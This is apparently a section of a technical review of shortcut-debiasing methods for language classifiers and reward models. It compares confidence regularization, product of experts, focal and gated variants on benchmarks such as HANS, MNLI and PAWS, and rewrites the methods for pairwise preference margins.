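Training a model on another model's probabilities is called knowledge distillation, or self-distillation when the two have the same architecture. The designer computes the targets once, before training the main model, and has no strength parameter to tune. However, the method requires training a third model, the teacher. Mendelson and Belinkov point out that the teacher must be trained before the main model, which makes it difficult to train everything in a single run.

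With two labels, flattening multiplies the teacher's log-odds by 1 − β. Suppose the teacher has learned the correct 0.8 for "yes" in the running example. If the answer is "yes", β is 0.7, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.42, and the target is 0.60. Other values of β give:

| β | Target for "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The target never falls below 0.5. For any β below 1, the exponent 1 − β is positive, so the larger of two probabilities stays larger, however many labels there are. Questions with the answer "no" have a β of 0.3, so their target still gives "yes" a probability of 0.73.

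### Where the correction has to come from

An unrestricted main expert predicts the average target for each input. In the running example, this is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.63, which matches PoE's value only by coincidence. The two methods give different results in the earlier variant, where the probability of "yes" given all the evidence is only 0.6. There, the optimal main expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.39 under PoE and 0.55 under confidence regularization, so with confidence regularization it still answers "yes".

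A main expert that matched its targets perfectly on all inputs would therefore always give the teacher's answer, so its accuracy on HANS would equal the teacher's. Any improvement must come from how the main expert generalizes from the training examples.

The unchanged ranking may also be a better explanation than a stronger training signal for why the method preserves ordinary accuracy. Suppose the bias expert gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.99. The target is then 0.61, so an undecided main expert gets an upward push of 0.11 on the correct label's logit, hardly more than the 0.10 under PoE. But unlike a flattened target, PoE can reward the main expert for giving a different answer from the teacher's.

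The targets could still weaken a shortcut if the teacher has fitted its training data. In the running example, 70% of the training questions that share the shortcut value have the answer "yes". Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.95 to the labeled answer for every question in this group, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". A main expert that has learned only the shortcut must make the same prediction for the whole group, so its best prediction is the average target, which is 0.68 for "yes" without flattening. Flattening lowers the 0.95 to 0.71 where the answer is "yes", but only to 0.89 where the answer is "no". The average target for "yes" falls to 0.53, so the shortcut is almost useless for predicting the targets, and the main expert has to learn other features to reduce its loss.

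Softening the targets helps little when the teacher follows the shortcut on a counterexample and gets it wrong, because β is low and the target stays close to the teacher's mistake. If the bias expert and the teacher both give the correct label a probability of 0.1, the target gives the wrong label 0.88. The main expert then learns the shortcut from an example where the shortcut fails.

Research on distillation makes the averaging explanation plausible. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) shows that self-distillation works roughly by averaging the labels of examples with similar features. The proof assumes fixed features and a linear approximation of the softmax. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often fail to match their teachers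 even when they have the capacity to, and that a closer match does not always improve generalization. *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) found that these deviations are systematic. Students tend to exaggerate the teacher's confidence or lack of it, and can outperform the teacher. None of these papers used flattened targets, so they don't establish what happens to a shortcut when the targets are flattened.

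### How much the flattening contributes

With BERT and a word-overlap bias expert, confidence regularization raised accuracy on HANS by eight points without lowering it on MNLI. Utama and colleagues also tested two partial versions. One is self-distillation without flattening. The other trains on the ordinary labels and weights each example by the probability the flattened target assigns to the correct label.

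| Training | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation only | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting only | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

Self-distillation uses no information about the shortcut, yet it accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points. Utama and colleagues report standard deviations of about one point for ordinary training and the full method, but none for the partial versions. The difference between the two partial versions therefore means little, but the full method's lead over both is probably real.

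The contribution of self-distillation may not generalize. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) compares models of several sizes trained with and without distillation, using ordinary training and several debiasing methods, though not confidence regularization. On text, distillation changed accuracy on shifted test sets by no more than about one point on average. Students smaller than their teachers often relied more on shortcuts than the teachers did.

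A better control comes from a related method. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, use the same flattening formula but replace β with a score that needs no bias expert. The score is high if the teacher relies on words that are strongly associated with a label, and if it already relied on the same words after one pass through the data. The main expert learns partly from the flattened targets and partly from the true labels, which should limit the damage from a teacher's mistakes. As a control, Du and colleagues assigned the scores to training examples at random:

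| Training | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20 | 75.38 | 52.17 |
| Random scores | 84.18 | 73.66 | 55.28 |
| Correct scores | 84.39 | 77.12 | 58.03 |

About half of the gain on HANS remained with random scores, so part of that gain came from distillation or from softer targets in general. On MNLI-hard, random scores reduced accuracy below that of ordinary training, so it matters there which examples are softened.

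The gain on HANS was also uneven. In Utama and colleagues' results, accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on pairs whose hypothesis is a continuous part of the premise, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". It rose from 57.9% to 67.2% on pairs whose hypothesis is a complete clause of the premise, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on pairs that share their words in a different order.

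In their follow-up work on unknown shortcuts, Utama and colleagues combined confidence regularization with a bias expert trained on a small sample of the data. The model reached 67.7% accuracy on HANS, close to the 69.1% with a known shortcut, and 83.9% on MNLI. On four other inference datasets, the version for word overlap gained 1.2 and 1.4 points on two and lost about half a point on the other two. The version for unknown shortcuts gained between 0.4 and 3.0 points on all four, perhaps because its bias expert captured more than one shortcut.

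### Calibration

Utama and colleagues expected softer targets to make the main expert less overconfident. Its average calibration error on MNLI fell from 9.0 to 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for PoE and 9.9 for learned-mixin. The error fell from 8.5 to 5.6 on MNLI pairs from genres absent from the training data.

This improvement depends on BERT being overconfident to begin with. In the running example, the teacher's 0.8 is already accurate, and flattening would make the main expert predict 0.63 for an answer that is right 80% of the time. The improvement may also not be entirely due to the bias expert. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) reports that self-distillation alone can improve calibration, and Utama and colleagues do not report the calibration error of their self-distillation-only model.

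### Question pairs, where the shortcut solves most of the data

The method worked least well on QQP. A bias expert that used only word overlap classified almost 80% of the training examples correctly. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of all examples, compared with 12% on MNLI. Utama and colleagues conclude that most targets were close to uniform and may have contained too little information to train the main expert well. The formula reduces a teacher probability of 0.99 to 0.71 when β is 0.8 and to 0.56 when β is 0.95.

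Ordinary accuracy fell from 88.4% to 85.0% on duplicates and from 92.5% to 91.5% on non-duplicates. On PAWS, accuracy on non-duplicates rose only from 9.8% to 19.8%, much less than with PoE, and accuracy on duplicates fell from 96.9% to 91.0%.

The averaging argument suggests why the gain is small. Flattening can make the shortcut almost uninformative, but the average target still gives the shortcut's answer slightly more probability. If the main expert has learned nothing else that distinguishes two questions with the same words, this small difference decides its answer.

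Adding more counterexamples helped. Utama and colleagues set aside 2,500 PAWS pairs for training and tested on the remaining 10,000. When they added all 2,500 to QQP, where they made up less than 1% of the training data, confidence regularization reached an overall accuracy of 77.05% on PAWS, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training on the same data. PoE reached 93% on non-duplicates but lost much of its accuracy on duplicates. Confidence regularization is therefore most attractive when ordinary accuracy matters and the training data contain enough examples that break the shortcut.

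### From softer targets to masked words

Later methods measure the shortcut or reduce confidence differently. For question answering, Wu and colleagues use several bias experts at once to flatten the teacher's predictions, which they consider a weaker intervention than weighting the loss directly. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) moves part of the correct label's probability to an extra class that is ignored after training. This raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.1% but lowered it on MNLI from 84.5% to 81.2%.

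Divergence-based regularization (*DBR*; Li, Tang et al., 2025) discourages confidence by hiding words instead of changing the targets. It first finds the three tokens in each example that contribute most to an ordinary BERT model's prediction of the correct label. To do this it uses integrated gradients, a technique that adds up the model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A small bias expert then predicts the label from these three tokens. DBR assumes that the more the expert's probabilities vary across the labels, the more the example depends on a shortcut.

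While the main expert trains, the method masks the three tokens at random, more often in examples with a high shortcut score. The loss is

cross-entropy on the original text + λ · JSD(prediction on the original text, prediction on the masked text).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the main expert is confident only when the three tokens are in its input, the second term is large. Unlike confidence regularization, DBR keeps the true labels as targets, but it adds a weight, λ, that must be chosen. λ was 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and 3 for FEVER.

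| Test set | Ordinary BERT | DBR | DBR, always masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 | 67.4 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 86.4 | 85.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 | 55.1 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.7 | 90.3 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 | 41.2 |

DBR improved every score on shifted test data and barely lowered scores on ordinary data, but it is not clearly better than confidence regularization. Li and colleagues list confidence regularization at 67.7% on HANS, which is its result for unknown shortcuts, while the original version reached 69.1%.

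The three tokens also probably capture more than shortcuts. The small bias expert predicted MNLI labels from them with 97.25% accuracy, while BERT, which reads both sentences in full, reaches only 84.5% on new pairs. Li and colleagues tested the bias expert on examples from MNLI's training set and used the correct label to choose the tokens, so the choice probably reveals much of the answer. Some of the masked words are therefore probably real evidence, as Li and colleagues acknowledge when explaining why they don't mask every example. They tested DBR only with BERT and left larger language models to future work.

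## What the comparisons show about accuracy, tuning and remaining bias

Researchers still disagree about whether debiasing has to lower accuracy on ordinary data, how much the methods' rankings depend on tuning on the test set, and whether the main model stops representing the shortcut. Scores from separate papers do little to settle these questions because each group built its own bias-only models. Better evidence comes from a few studies that ran several methods side by side, nearly all using BERT.

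### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A model that ignores a shortcut must predict less well if the shortcut carries information that the rest of the input lacks. On the synthetic Indicator dataset, a main expert that ignored the added token would lose about 7.5 points where the token still predicts the label. Predictions can also get worse without reducing accuracy. In the running example, lowering the probability of "yes" from 0.8 to 0.63 raises the average cross-entropy from 0.500 to 0.567, but the answer is still "yes". Accuracy falls only on examples where the shortcut decides the answer, and none of these studies measures how many such examples MNLI contains.

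Utama and colleagues compared three methods using the same bias expert and ran every experiment five times. They had no shifted data for tuning the entropy penalty, so learned-mixin +H used its default weights. The table shows average accuracy and, for HANS, the standard deviation between runs. In the last two columns, the first figure is for ordinary data.

| Training | HANS | MNLI / MNLI-hard | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric |
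|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.1 ± 1.1 | 84.3 / 76.8 | 85.8 / 57.9 |
| PoE | 69.2 ± 2.6 | 83.5 / 79.8 | 83.3 / 61.7 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 64.9 ± 2.4 | 80.5 / 79.2 | 83.1 / 60.4 |
| Confidence regularization | 69.1 ± 1.2 | 84.6 / 78.3 | 86.4 / 60.5 |

Only confidence regularization kept ordinary accuracy on both MNLI and FEVER, but PoE scored higher on MNLI-hard and FEVER-Symmetric. The choice between them therefore depends partly on which accuracy matters more. Learned-mixin +H did worse than PoE on every measure.

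PoE and confidence regularization tied on HANS. PoE lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set in that experiment, but this figure comes from a single model because submissions were limited, and single-model figures can mislead. With the hypothesis-only expert, for example, the submitted PoE model scored 0.8 points above ordinary BERT on test pairs from unfamiliar genres, but PoE's average over five runs was 0.9 points below BERT's on development pairs from those genres.

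Question pairs show a sharper trade-off. The last column is the plain average of the two PAWS scores, calculated here.

| Training | QQP: duplicates / others | PAWS: duplicates / others | PAWS average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 / 92.5 | 96.9 / 9.8 | 53.4 |
| PoE | 80.8 / 93.5 | 71.0 / 49.9 | 60.5 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 77.5 / 91.9 | 69.7 / 51.7 | 60.7 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 / 91.5 | 91.0 / 19.8 | 55.4 |

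On PAWS, PoE gained 40 points on non-duplicates but lost 26 on duplicates, so the average of the two scores rose by only 7. Much of the apparent gain on non-duplicates comes from answering "not a duplicate" more often. A model that guessed without using the input could raise its non-duplicate score the same way, but its average would stay at 50.

Clark and colleagues obtained a different ranking on HANS. With BERT, plain reweighting beat every ensemble and lowered MNLI accuracy less than PoE did.

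| Training | BERT: HANS / MNLI | Recurrent network: HANS / MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.40 / 84.24 | 50.58 / 78.73 |
| Reweighting | 69.19 / 83.54 | 52.85 / 77.03 |
| PoE | 67.92 / 82.97 | 53.69 / 76.63 |
| Learned-mixin | 64.00 / 84.29 | 51.65 / 78.05 |
| Learned-mixin +H | 66.15 / 83.97 | 53.35 / 74.50 |

The result does not hold on their other tasks. Reweighting scored 41.55 F1 on Adversarial SQuAD, a point below ordinary training, and was also slightly below ordinary training on TriviaQA-CP with locations held out. This is expected, because reweighting barely corrects for the shortcut when there are many possible answers. PoE raised the score on the held-out location questions from 41.23 to 44.42 and the score on ordinary data from 59.27 to 60.02, so a gain on shifted data does not always lower the score on ordinary data.

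Reweighting's 1.27-point lead over PoE on HANS is also small compared with the variation between runs. Clark and colleagues noticed high variance with BERT and suspected that the ensembles made it worse. Ordinary training also varies widely. When Mendelson and Belinkov trained BERT on MNLI with five random seeds, its accuracy on HANS pairs with shuffled words where the shortcut fails averaged 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points.

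In Utama and colleagues' experiments, PoE's results had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. If both methods vary that much, each would need about 34 runs for a 1.27-point gap to reach twice its standard error. On ordinary MNLI data, the standard deviation was at most 0.4 points, so the loss of accuracy there from debiasing is better established than the differences in how much each method helps.

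A second comparison suggests that the loss in accuracy depends heavily on the bias-only model. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used TinyBERT, a small general-purpose model, as the bias-only model for all methods. It also proposed a contrastive method that directly changes the main model's internal representation.

| Training | MNLI / HANS | FEVER / FEVER-Symmetric |
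|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.16 / 61.22 | 87.06 / 56.53 |
| Reweighting | 82.56 / 66.18 | 83.45 / 61.56 |
| PoE | 81.62 / 67.27 | 82.23 / 62.19 |
| Confidence regularization | 84.15 / 64.89 | 85.31 / 59.69 |
| Contrastive method | 84.19 / 68.30 | 87.12 / 63.27 |

Here PoE scored 2.4 points higher than confidence regularization on HANS and 2.5 points lower on MNLI. Across the three studies, PoE reduced MNLI accuracy by 0.8 points with a hypothesis-only expert, 1.3 with word-overlap features and 2.5 with TinyBERT. Training settings also differed, but the order is consistent with stronger bias experts reducing MNLI accuracy more.

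On FEVER, Utama and colleagues also tested a reweighting method that used correlations between word pairs and labels instead of their shared bias expert. It matched PoE's 61.7% on FEVER-Symmetric and lost only 0.3 points on ordinary data, while reweighting with TinyBERT lost 3.6. Giving easy examples less weight therefore does not always cause a large drop in accuracy on ordinary data, contrary to the main objection behind confidence regularization.

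The trade-off also appears in work on reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reweights preference data without a bias expert. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, one set of weights raised a model's accuracy on the hard pairs from 44.3% to 57.9% but lowered it on the easy ones from 87.7% to 71.7%. A milder set reached 51.0% on the hard pairs and 86.6% on the easy ones.

One could train two ordinary models on equally large samples of MNLI, one unbalanced and one in which every shortcut value occurs equally often with every label. The difference in their accuracy on ordinary test data would estimate how much accuracy a model unavoidably loses by ignoring the shortcut, apart from any loss due to a particular debiasing method. A debiased model that loses much more than this is wasting training data, and one that loses much less may still be using the shortcut.

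### Tuning on the test set

VQA-CP shows how much a designer can gain by knowing how the test set differs from the training set. Its creators grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then assigned each group at random to training or testing, so an answer that is common for a type of question in training is usually rare in testing. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that most methods exploit this pattern, deliberately or not. It also found that many researchers choose their settings on the test set because VQA-CP has no official validation set.

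To show how far this can go, they built several simple baselines:

- **Inverted guessing** ignores the image and draws a random answer, favoring answers that were rare for that type of question in training.
- **Top answer masked** takes an ordinary model and replaces its first choice with its second.
- **The random-image penalty** pairs training questions with the wrong images and penalizes the model for giving the correct answer a high probability on these pairs.

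The table gives accuracy on the VQA-CP test set, then on 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held out from the training set. They list no held-out scores for learned-mixin.

| Method | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other | Held-out training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 | 64.73 |
| Inverted guessing | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 | 24.35 |
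| Top answer masked | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 | 30.90 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 5 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 | 59.28 |
| Random-image penalty, weight 12 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 | 54.24 |
| Learned-mixin | 48.78 | 72.78 | 14.61 | 45.58 | – |
| Learned-mixin +H | 52.01 | 72.58 | 31.12 | 46.97 | – |

Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no and number questions without using the images. The scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no, 15% ask for a number and 56% are of other kinds. An ordinary model that used inverted guessing for the first two kinds would therefore score about 56% overall, four points more than learned-mixin +H. Such a model would be easy to build, because a simple classifier can recognize the kind of question more than 99% of the time.

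Weighted by the same shares, yes/no questions contributed almost 9 of the 10 points by which learned-mixin beat the ordinary model, and other questions contributed about 1. The entropy penalty added 3.2 more points, mostly from number questions. Most of the improvement thus came from the questions where guessing against the training data works best.

Raising the weight of the random-image penalty from 5 to 12 added 4 points to the overall test score but lowered accuracy on other questions by almost 2 points. Clark and colleagues also chose their entropy weight by the overall test score, which favors gains on the easily guessed questions.

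Researchers usually check ordinary accuracy by retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced, but this can miss most of the loss in accuracy. With a weight of 12, the random-image penalty lowered accuracy by 10.5 points on the held-out VQA-CP questions but by only 2.7 points after retraining on VQA v2. The entropy penalty lowered learned-mixin's accuracy by about seven points even on VQA v2, so the drop on ordinary VQA-CP questions may be larger.

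Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both shifted and ordinary data, with the ordinary questions held out from VQA-CP's training set. They also recommend judging methods only by the "other" questions, whose answers are hard to guess. When they trained and tested on those questions alone, the best weight for the random-image penalty raised test accuracy from 45.96% to 47.95% and lowered held-out accuracy by 2.25 points. The test gain is real but modest, and much smaller than the 16 points the penalty appeared to add overall. They also ask researchers to tune baselines as carefully as new methods and to average results over several random seeds when gains are small. For future benchmarks, they suggest several test sets with different kinds and degrees of shift.

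On HANS, learned-mixin +H scored below PoE even with tuning. It trailed by four points with the default weight in Utama and colleagues' study, and by almost two when Clark and colleagues tuned the weight on the test set. On Adversarial SQuAD, it led PoE by 4.7 points with a tuned weight, but a fair test of that lead would need a weight fixed in advance.

Researchers can also use knowledge of the test set when they design the bias expert. The distractor sentences in Adversarial SQuAD never repeat a number or pronoun from the question, so Clark and colleagues built a second version of their word-matching expert that ignored numbers and pronouns. PoE scored 44.41 F1 with the general version and 47.17 with the tailored one, compared with 42.54 for ordinary training. More than half of the gain with the tailored expert depended on a detail of how the test set was made.

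Lyu and colleagues' contrastive method uses the bias expert's confident mistakes to select training examples, with a confidence threshold of 0.6. Accuracy on HANS was 68.30% at this threshold but 64.91% at 0.8, which is below PoE. The other settings they varied also match the values that scored best on HANS. If they chose these values by looking at HANS, tuning explains part of the method's lead, as it does for DFL, whose best HANS score came from a γ chosen on the test data.

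A model can raise its score on MNLI-hard and PAWS, but not on HANS, merely by answering against the shortcut. Reporting results for each class separately, as Utama and colleagues did for PAWS, shows when a model is doing this and takes no extra work.

Newer methods can have many more settings. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons in a reward model to correct for five biases, and its search covered 16,807 combinations of settings. With that many candidates, some will score well by luck, so separate data for selection is essential.

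Researchers could rank the methods convincingly by choosing every setting without looking at the final test set, for example by tuning on shifted data for a different shortcut. They would then test the models on two sets that target the same shortcut but are built differently. A method that merely learned to answer against the pattern in the training data should do well on only one of them.

### Whether the shortcut remains in the representation

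Mendelson and Belinkov used probes to examine what information a model keeps, which a good score on shifted data does not show. They fine-tuned BERT with and without debiasing, then trained a linear classifier to detect each shortcut feature in the vector BERT uses to predict the label. The features were whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise, whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether the hypothesis contains a negative word such as "nobody". Half the examples in each probing dataset had the feature.

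The probe was evaluated by its accuracy and a compression score. Without any information about the examples, transmitting each yes/no label takes one bit. If the vectors help predict the labels, fewer bits are needed, and compression is the original total divided by the reduced total. A score of 4 means an average of a quarter of a bit per label. The score is higher when a probe can learn the feature from few examples, so it measures how easy the feature is to extract as well as whether it is present.

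They tested PoE, DFL and confidence regularization with several kinds of bias expert, but not learned-mixin. The table shows some of their results for word overlap on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on HANS pairs with shuffled words where the shortcut fails.

| Training (bias expert) | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
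| PoE (overlap features) | 4.0 | 91.7 | 65.3 |
| DFL (overlap features) | 4.0 | 92.6 | 67.4 |
| Confidence regularization (BERT trained on a small sample) | 4.6 | 92.3 | 53.2 |
| DFL (TinyBERT) | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

Every debiased model did better on HANS than the ordinarily trained model, but the shortcut was also easier to extract from it. Results on other data were mostly similar, though on SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of DFL had lower compression than ordinary training, meaning the shortcut was harder to extract.

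Mendelson and Belinkov also report that models with larger gains on shifted data tended to have more extractable shortcuts. This evidence is weaker because the correlations range from −0.26 for negative words on MNLI to 0.76 for the same feature on SNLI, and each rests on only six to eight models. None of the seven correlations is statistically significant at the 5% level.

A controlled experiment with DFL is more persuasive. Raising γ from 1 to 4, with nothing else changed, made word overlap steadily easier to extract from the models. Nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, showed little change on average, so the models were not simply encoding more of everything.

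The formulas suggest one reason, which Mendelson and Belinkov did not test. In the running example, DFL's optimal log-odds are 0.54 + (1 − γ) · 0.85, where 0.54 is the evidence without the shortcut. At γ = 1 the shortcut drops out. At γ = 2 the main expert must weight the shortcut as heavily as it would under ordinary training, but in the opposite direction, so it needs the same information. Larger values of γ require an even stronger opposite weight. This may explain the effect of γ, but not why PoE, which should cancel the shortcut exactly, also made the shortcut easier to extract.

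The main reply to these findings is that a model can encode a feature without using it. The final layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its weights can cancel the direction a probe uses. Mendelson and Belinkov accept that a feature that is easier to extract isn't necessarily harmful and may even help. For example, a model needs to recognize negation to understand many sentences.

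The contrastive method is a useful test of this reply because it is designed to remove the shortcut from the representation. During training, it pulls an example's vector toward those of examples with the same label that the bias expert treats as different, and away from those of examples with another label that the expert treats as similar. On MNLI, Lyu and colleagues found that this lowered compression for word overlap from 3.29 to 2.79, while PoE raised it to 3.68 and confidence regularization to 4.34. The probe still detected overlap with 85% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, so the method weakened the shortcut but did not remove it.

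PoE and the contrastive method therefore moved the shortcut's extractability in opposite directions, yet their HANS scores differed by only a point. Predictions can evidently improve without the shortcut becoming harder to extract, and debiasing doesn't have to make it easier to extract.

Work on pruning supports the distinction between having a shortcut and using it. *Debiasing Masks* (Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and searches for weights to switch off. The masked model behaves in a less biased way, and removing the mask restores the original behavior. The biased model already contained most of what was needed to make better predictions.

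Determining whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs, and statistical tests keep those that correlate with a label. Another language model then rewrites each example to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the two sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label drops significantly, the classifier was using the pattern.

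BERT used nine of ten patterns correlated with labels in MNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, used six. RoBERTa was unaffected by patterns associated with "contradiction" that BERT relied on, although both had trained on the same data. In sentiment classification, the procedure found no pattern that the model used, and debiasing against the correlated patterns did not help.

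Testing a main expert with the same edits before and after debiasing would show better than a probe whether it still uses the shortcut. If removing word overlap no longer changes its predictions, the main expert has stopped using that shortcut, even if its vectors still encode it. Probes would still help assess a different risk, since later fine-tuning could make the model rely on an encoded shortcut again.

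### Evidence from newer language models

Models newer than BERT also show the overlap shortcut. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports HANS scores for two open models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They were right on about 99% of the pairs where the overlap rule gives the correct answer, but on only 42% and 43% of the pairs where it fails. Both scored above 91% on MNLI.

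There is very little evidence on how the bias-expert methods compare on large language models. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on rebalanced data, but its training baselines are ordinary fine-tuning and one earlier debiasing method, Razor. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) compares methods for prompting models and calibrating their answers. These methods generally helped, but even a model with about 200 billion parameters still performed poorly on examples that combined five shortcuts.

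*Shortcuts in the Tail* tests models up to Qwen 2.5 7B. It compares its compression method with other ways of truncating the fine-tuning update and with LoRA, which restricts the update during training, but not with any bias-expert method. The compression method reduced the gap between ordinary and shortcut-breaking examples by 23% to 68%, though part of this reduction may come from moving the model back toward its state before fine-tuning.

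Studies that do include bias-expert methods have stayed with small models. Mathew used one with 14 million parameters. In 2025, Li and colleagues used BERT and copied the scores for reweighting, PoE and confidence regularization from an earlier paper on unknown shortcuts. They also list learned-mixin with a word-overlap expert and no entropy penalty. PoE appears to lower the MNLI score by 3.8 points and learned-mixin by only 0.2, but the two methods used different bias experts.

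A useful new comparison would be to fine-tune one recent model with PoE, DFL, confidence regularization and ordinary training, using the same bias expert and at least ten seeds. Recent models may need less debiasing because pretraining already gives them other evidence to rely on, or they may reproduce the bias expert more easily and so cancel a learned gate more completely. The BERT results can't show which is true.

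## The same methods written for pairwise preferences

Predicting which of two responses is preferred is a classification problem with two labels, "A is better" and "B is better", so all four methods also apply to reward models. They become simpler because the log-odds of the two labels are the margin between the two rewards, which makes each method an operation on margins.

Let d be the data's margin for A over B, meaning the log-odds that annotators choose A in pairs exactly like this one. Let β be the bias expert's margin, and let m = r(x, A) − r(x, B) be the main expert's. A bias expert for length can be as simple as β = w · (length of A − length of B), where the designer fits the weight w by logistic regression.

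In the running example, A now has 300 words and B has 200. Annotators choose A in 80% of pairs exactly like this one and the longer response in 70% of all pairs with the same difference in length. So d is 1.39, β is 0.85, and ordinary training gives the main expert a margin of 1.39. Real length effects are often weaker. In the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues, a bias expert whose only input was which response was longer would have a β between 0.23 and 0.54.

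### Product of experts adds rewards

A margin of m means that the odds in favor of A are e^m to 1. Multiplying the two models' probabilities multiplies their odds, and e^m · e^β = e^(m+β), so the combined probability that A is better is σ(m + β). If the bias expert is also a Bradley–Terry model, with a score s for each response, then β = s(x, A) − s(x, B), and the combination is a Bradley–Terry model with the reward r + s.

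On unlimited data, the loss is lowest when m + β equals d, so the main expert learns

m = d − β.

In the example this is again 0.54, or a probability of 0.63. When d is positive, the main expert reverses the choice implied by the data exactly when β is larger than d. This is Xiong and colleagues' theorem about ordinary accuracy, restated for margins. They prove it for two equally common labels, an assumption that is a simplification for language inference but holds exactly for response pairs.

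PoE needs only one extra term in existing training code. Lambert describes a loss that Meta used for the reward models of Llama 2,

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) − μ),

where μ is larger when annotators rated the chosen response as much better. PoE has the same form, with μ equal to minus the bias expert's margin for the chosen response. If annotators chose the longer response in the example, μ is −0.85, and an undecided main expert gets a push of 0.30 on its margin. If they chose the shorter one, μ is +0.85 and the push is 0.70. Ordinary training gives 0.50 in both cases.

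Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, proposed PoE for reward models, but their printed formula differs from this derivation. It adds the logarithms of the two rewards, applies a softmax and puts the result into the Bradley–Terry loss. Taken literally, the formula fails for negative rewards, which have no logarithm. The softmax also keeps each response's value between 0 and 1, so two values differ by less than 1. The combined probability therefore stays below σ(1) ≈ 0.73 and cannot reach the example's 0.8. The notation may be loose, but an implementation should add the rewards directly.

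Pairwise preferences avoid one complication of classification, the class prior that Clark and colleagues leave out of the PoE formula. If the responses are in random order, each label has a prior of one half, and dividing by it changes nothing. Always listing the chosen response first is also harmless if both experts score each response separately, because swapping the responses then only changes the sign of the margins. But a bias expert that takes both lengths as input and has an intercept would learn from such data that the first response always wins, so the designer should shuffle the order or leave out the intercept.

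Another reason to score responses separately is that margins from a scalar reward must add up: the margin of A over C equals the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Suppose the bias expert always favors the longer response by 0.85, whatever the difference in length. For responses of 300, 200 and 100 words, it favors the longest over the shortest by 0.85, but its margins for 300 over 200 and 200 over 100 sum to 1.70. If d adds up, no scalar reward can equal d − β on all three pairs, so the main expert learns a compromise. The linear expert avoids this problem because its margins add up.

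### Conditions on a learned gate

With learned-mixin, the combined margin is m + gβ and the main expert learns d − gβ. As in classification, the loss does not determine g.

With pairs, the gate must also stay the same when the two responses are swapped. Otherwise the model's probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A do not sum to one. A gate that depends on the order can also learn the label if the data list the chosen response first. It can become large whenever the first response is longer and zero whenever it is shorter. The gated bias expert then predicts the choice almost perfectly by itself in the 70% of pairs where annotators chose the longer response. The main expert learns mostly from the other 30%, where the shorter response won, so it learns to prefer short responses. A gate computed from the chosen response alone has the same flaw.

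One safe choice is g = softplus(w · (h_A + h_B)), where h_A and h_B are the hidden vectors of the two responses, because the sum is the same in either order. The difference h_A − h_B would not work, because it changes sign when the responses are swapped.

A gate could instead depend only on the prompt, which makes it symmetric automatically. A designer might want this because some prompts call for long answers and others don't. But then

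g(x)β = g(x)s(x, A) − g(x)s(x, B),

which is itself a difference between two scalar scores. The main expert can cancel it exactly by subtracting g(x)s(x, y) from the reward of each response y. Every prompt gate, including zero, therefore fits the data equally well, and the non-uniqueness is as complete as in classification.

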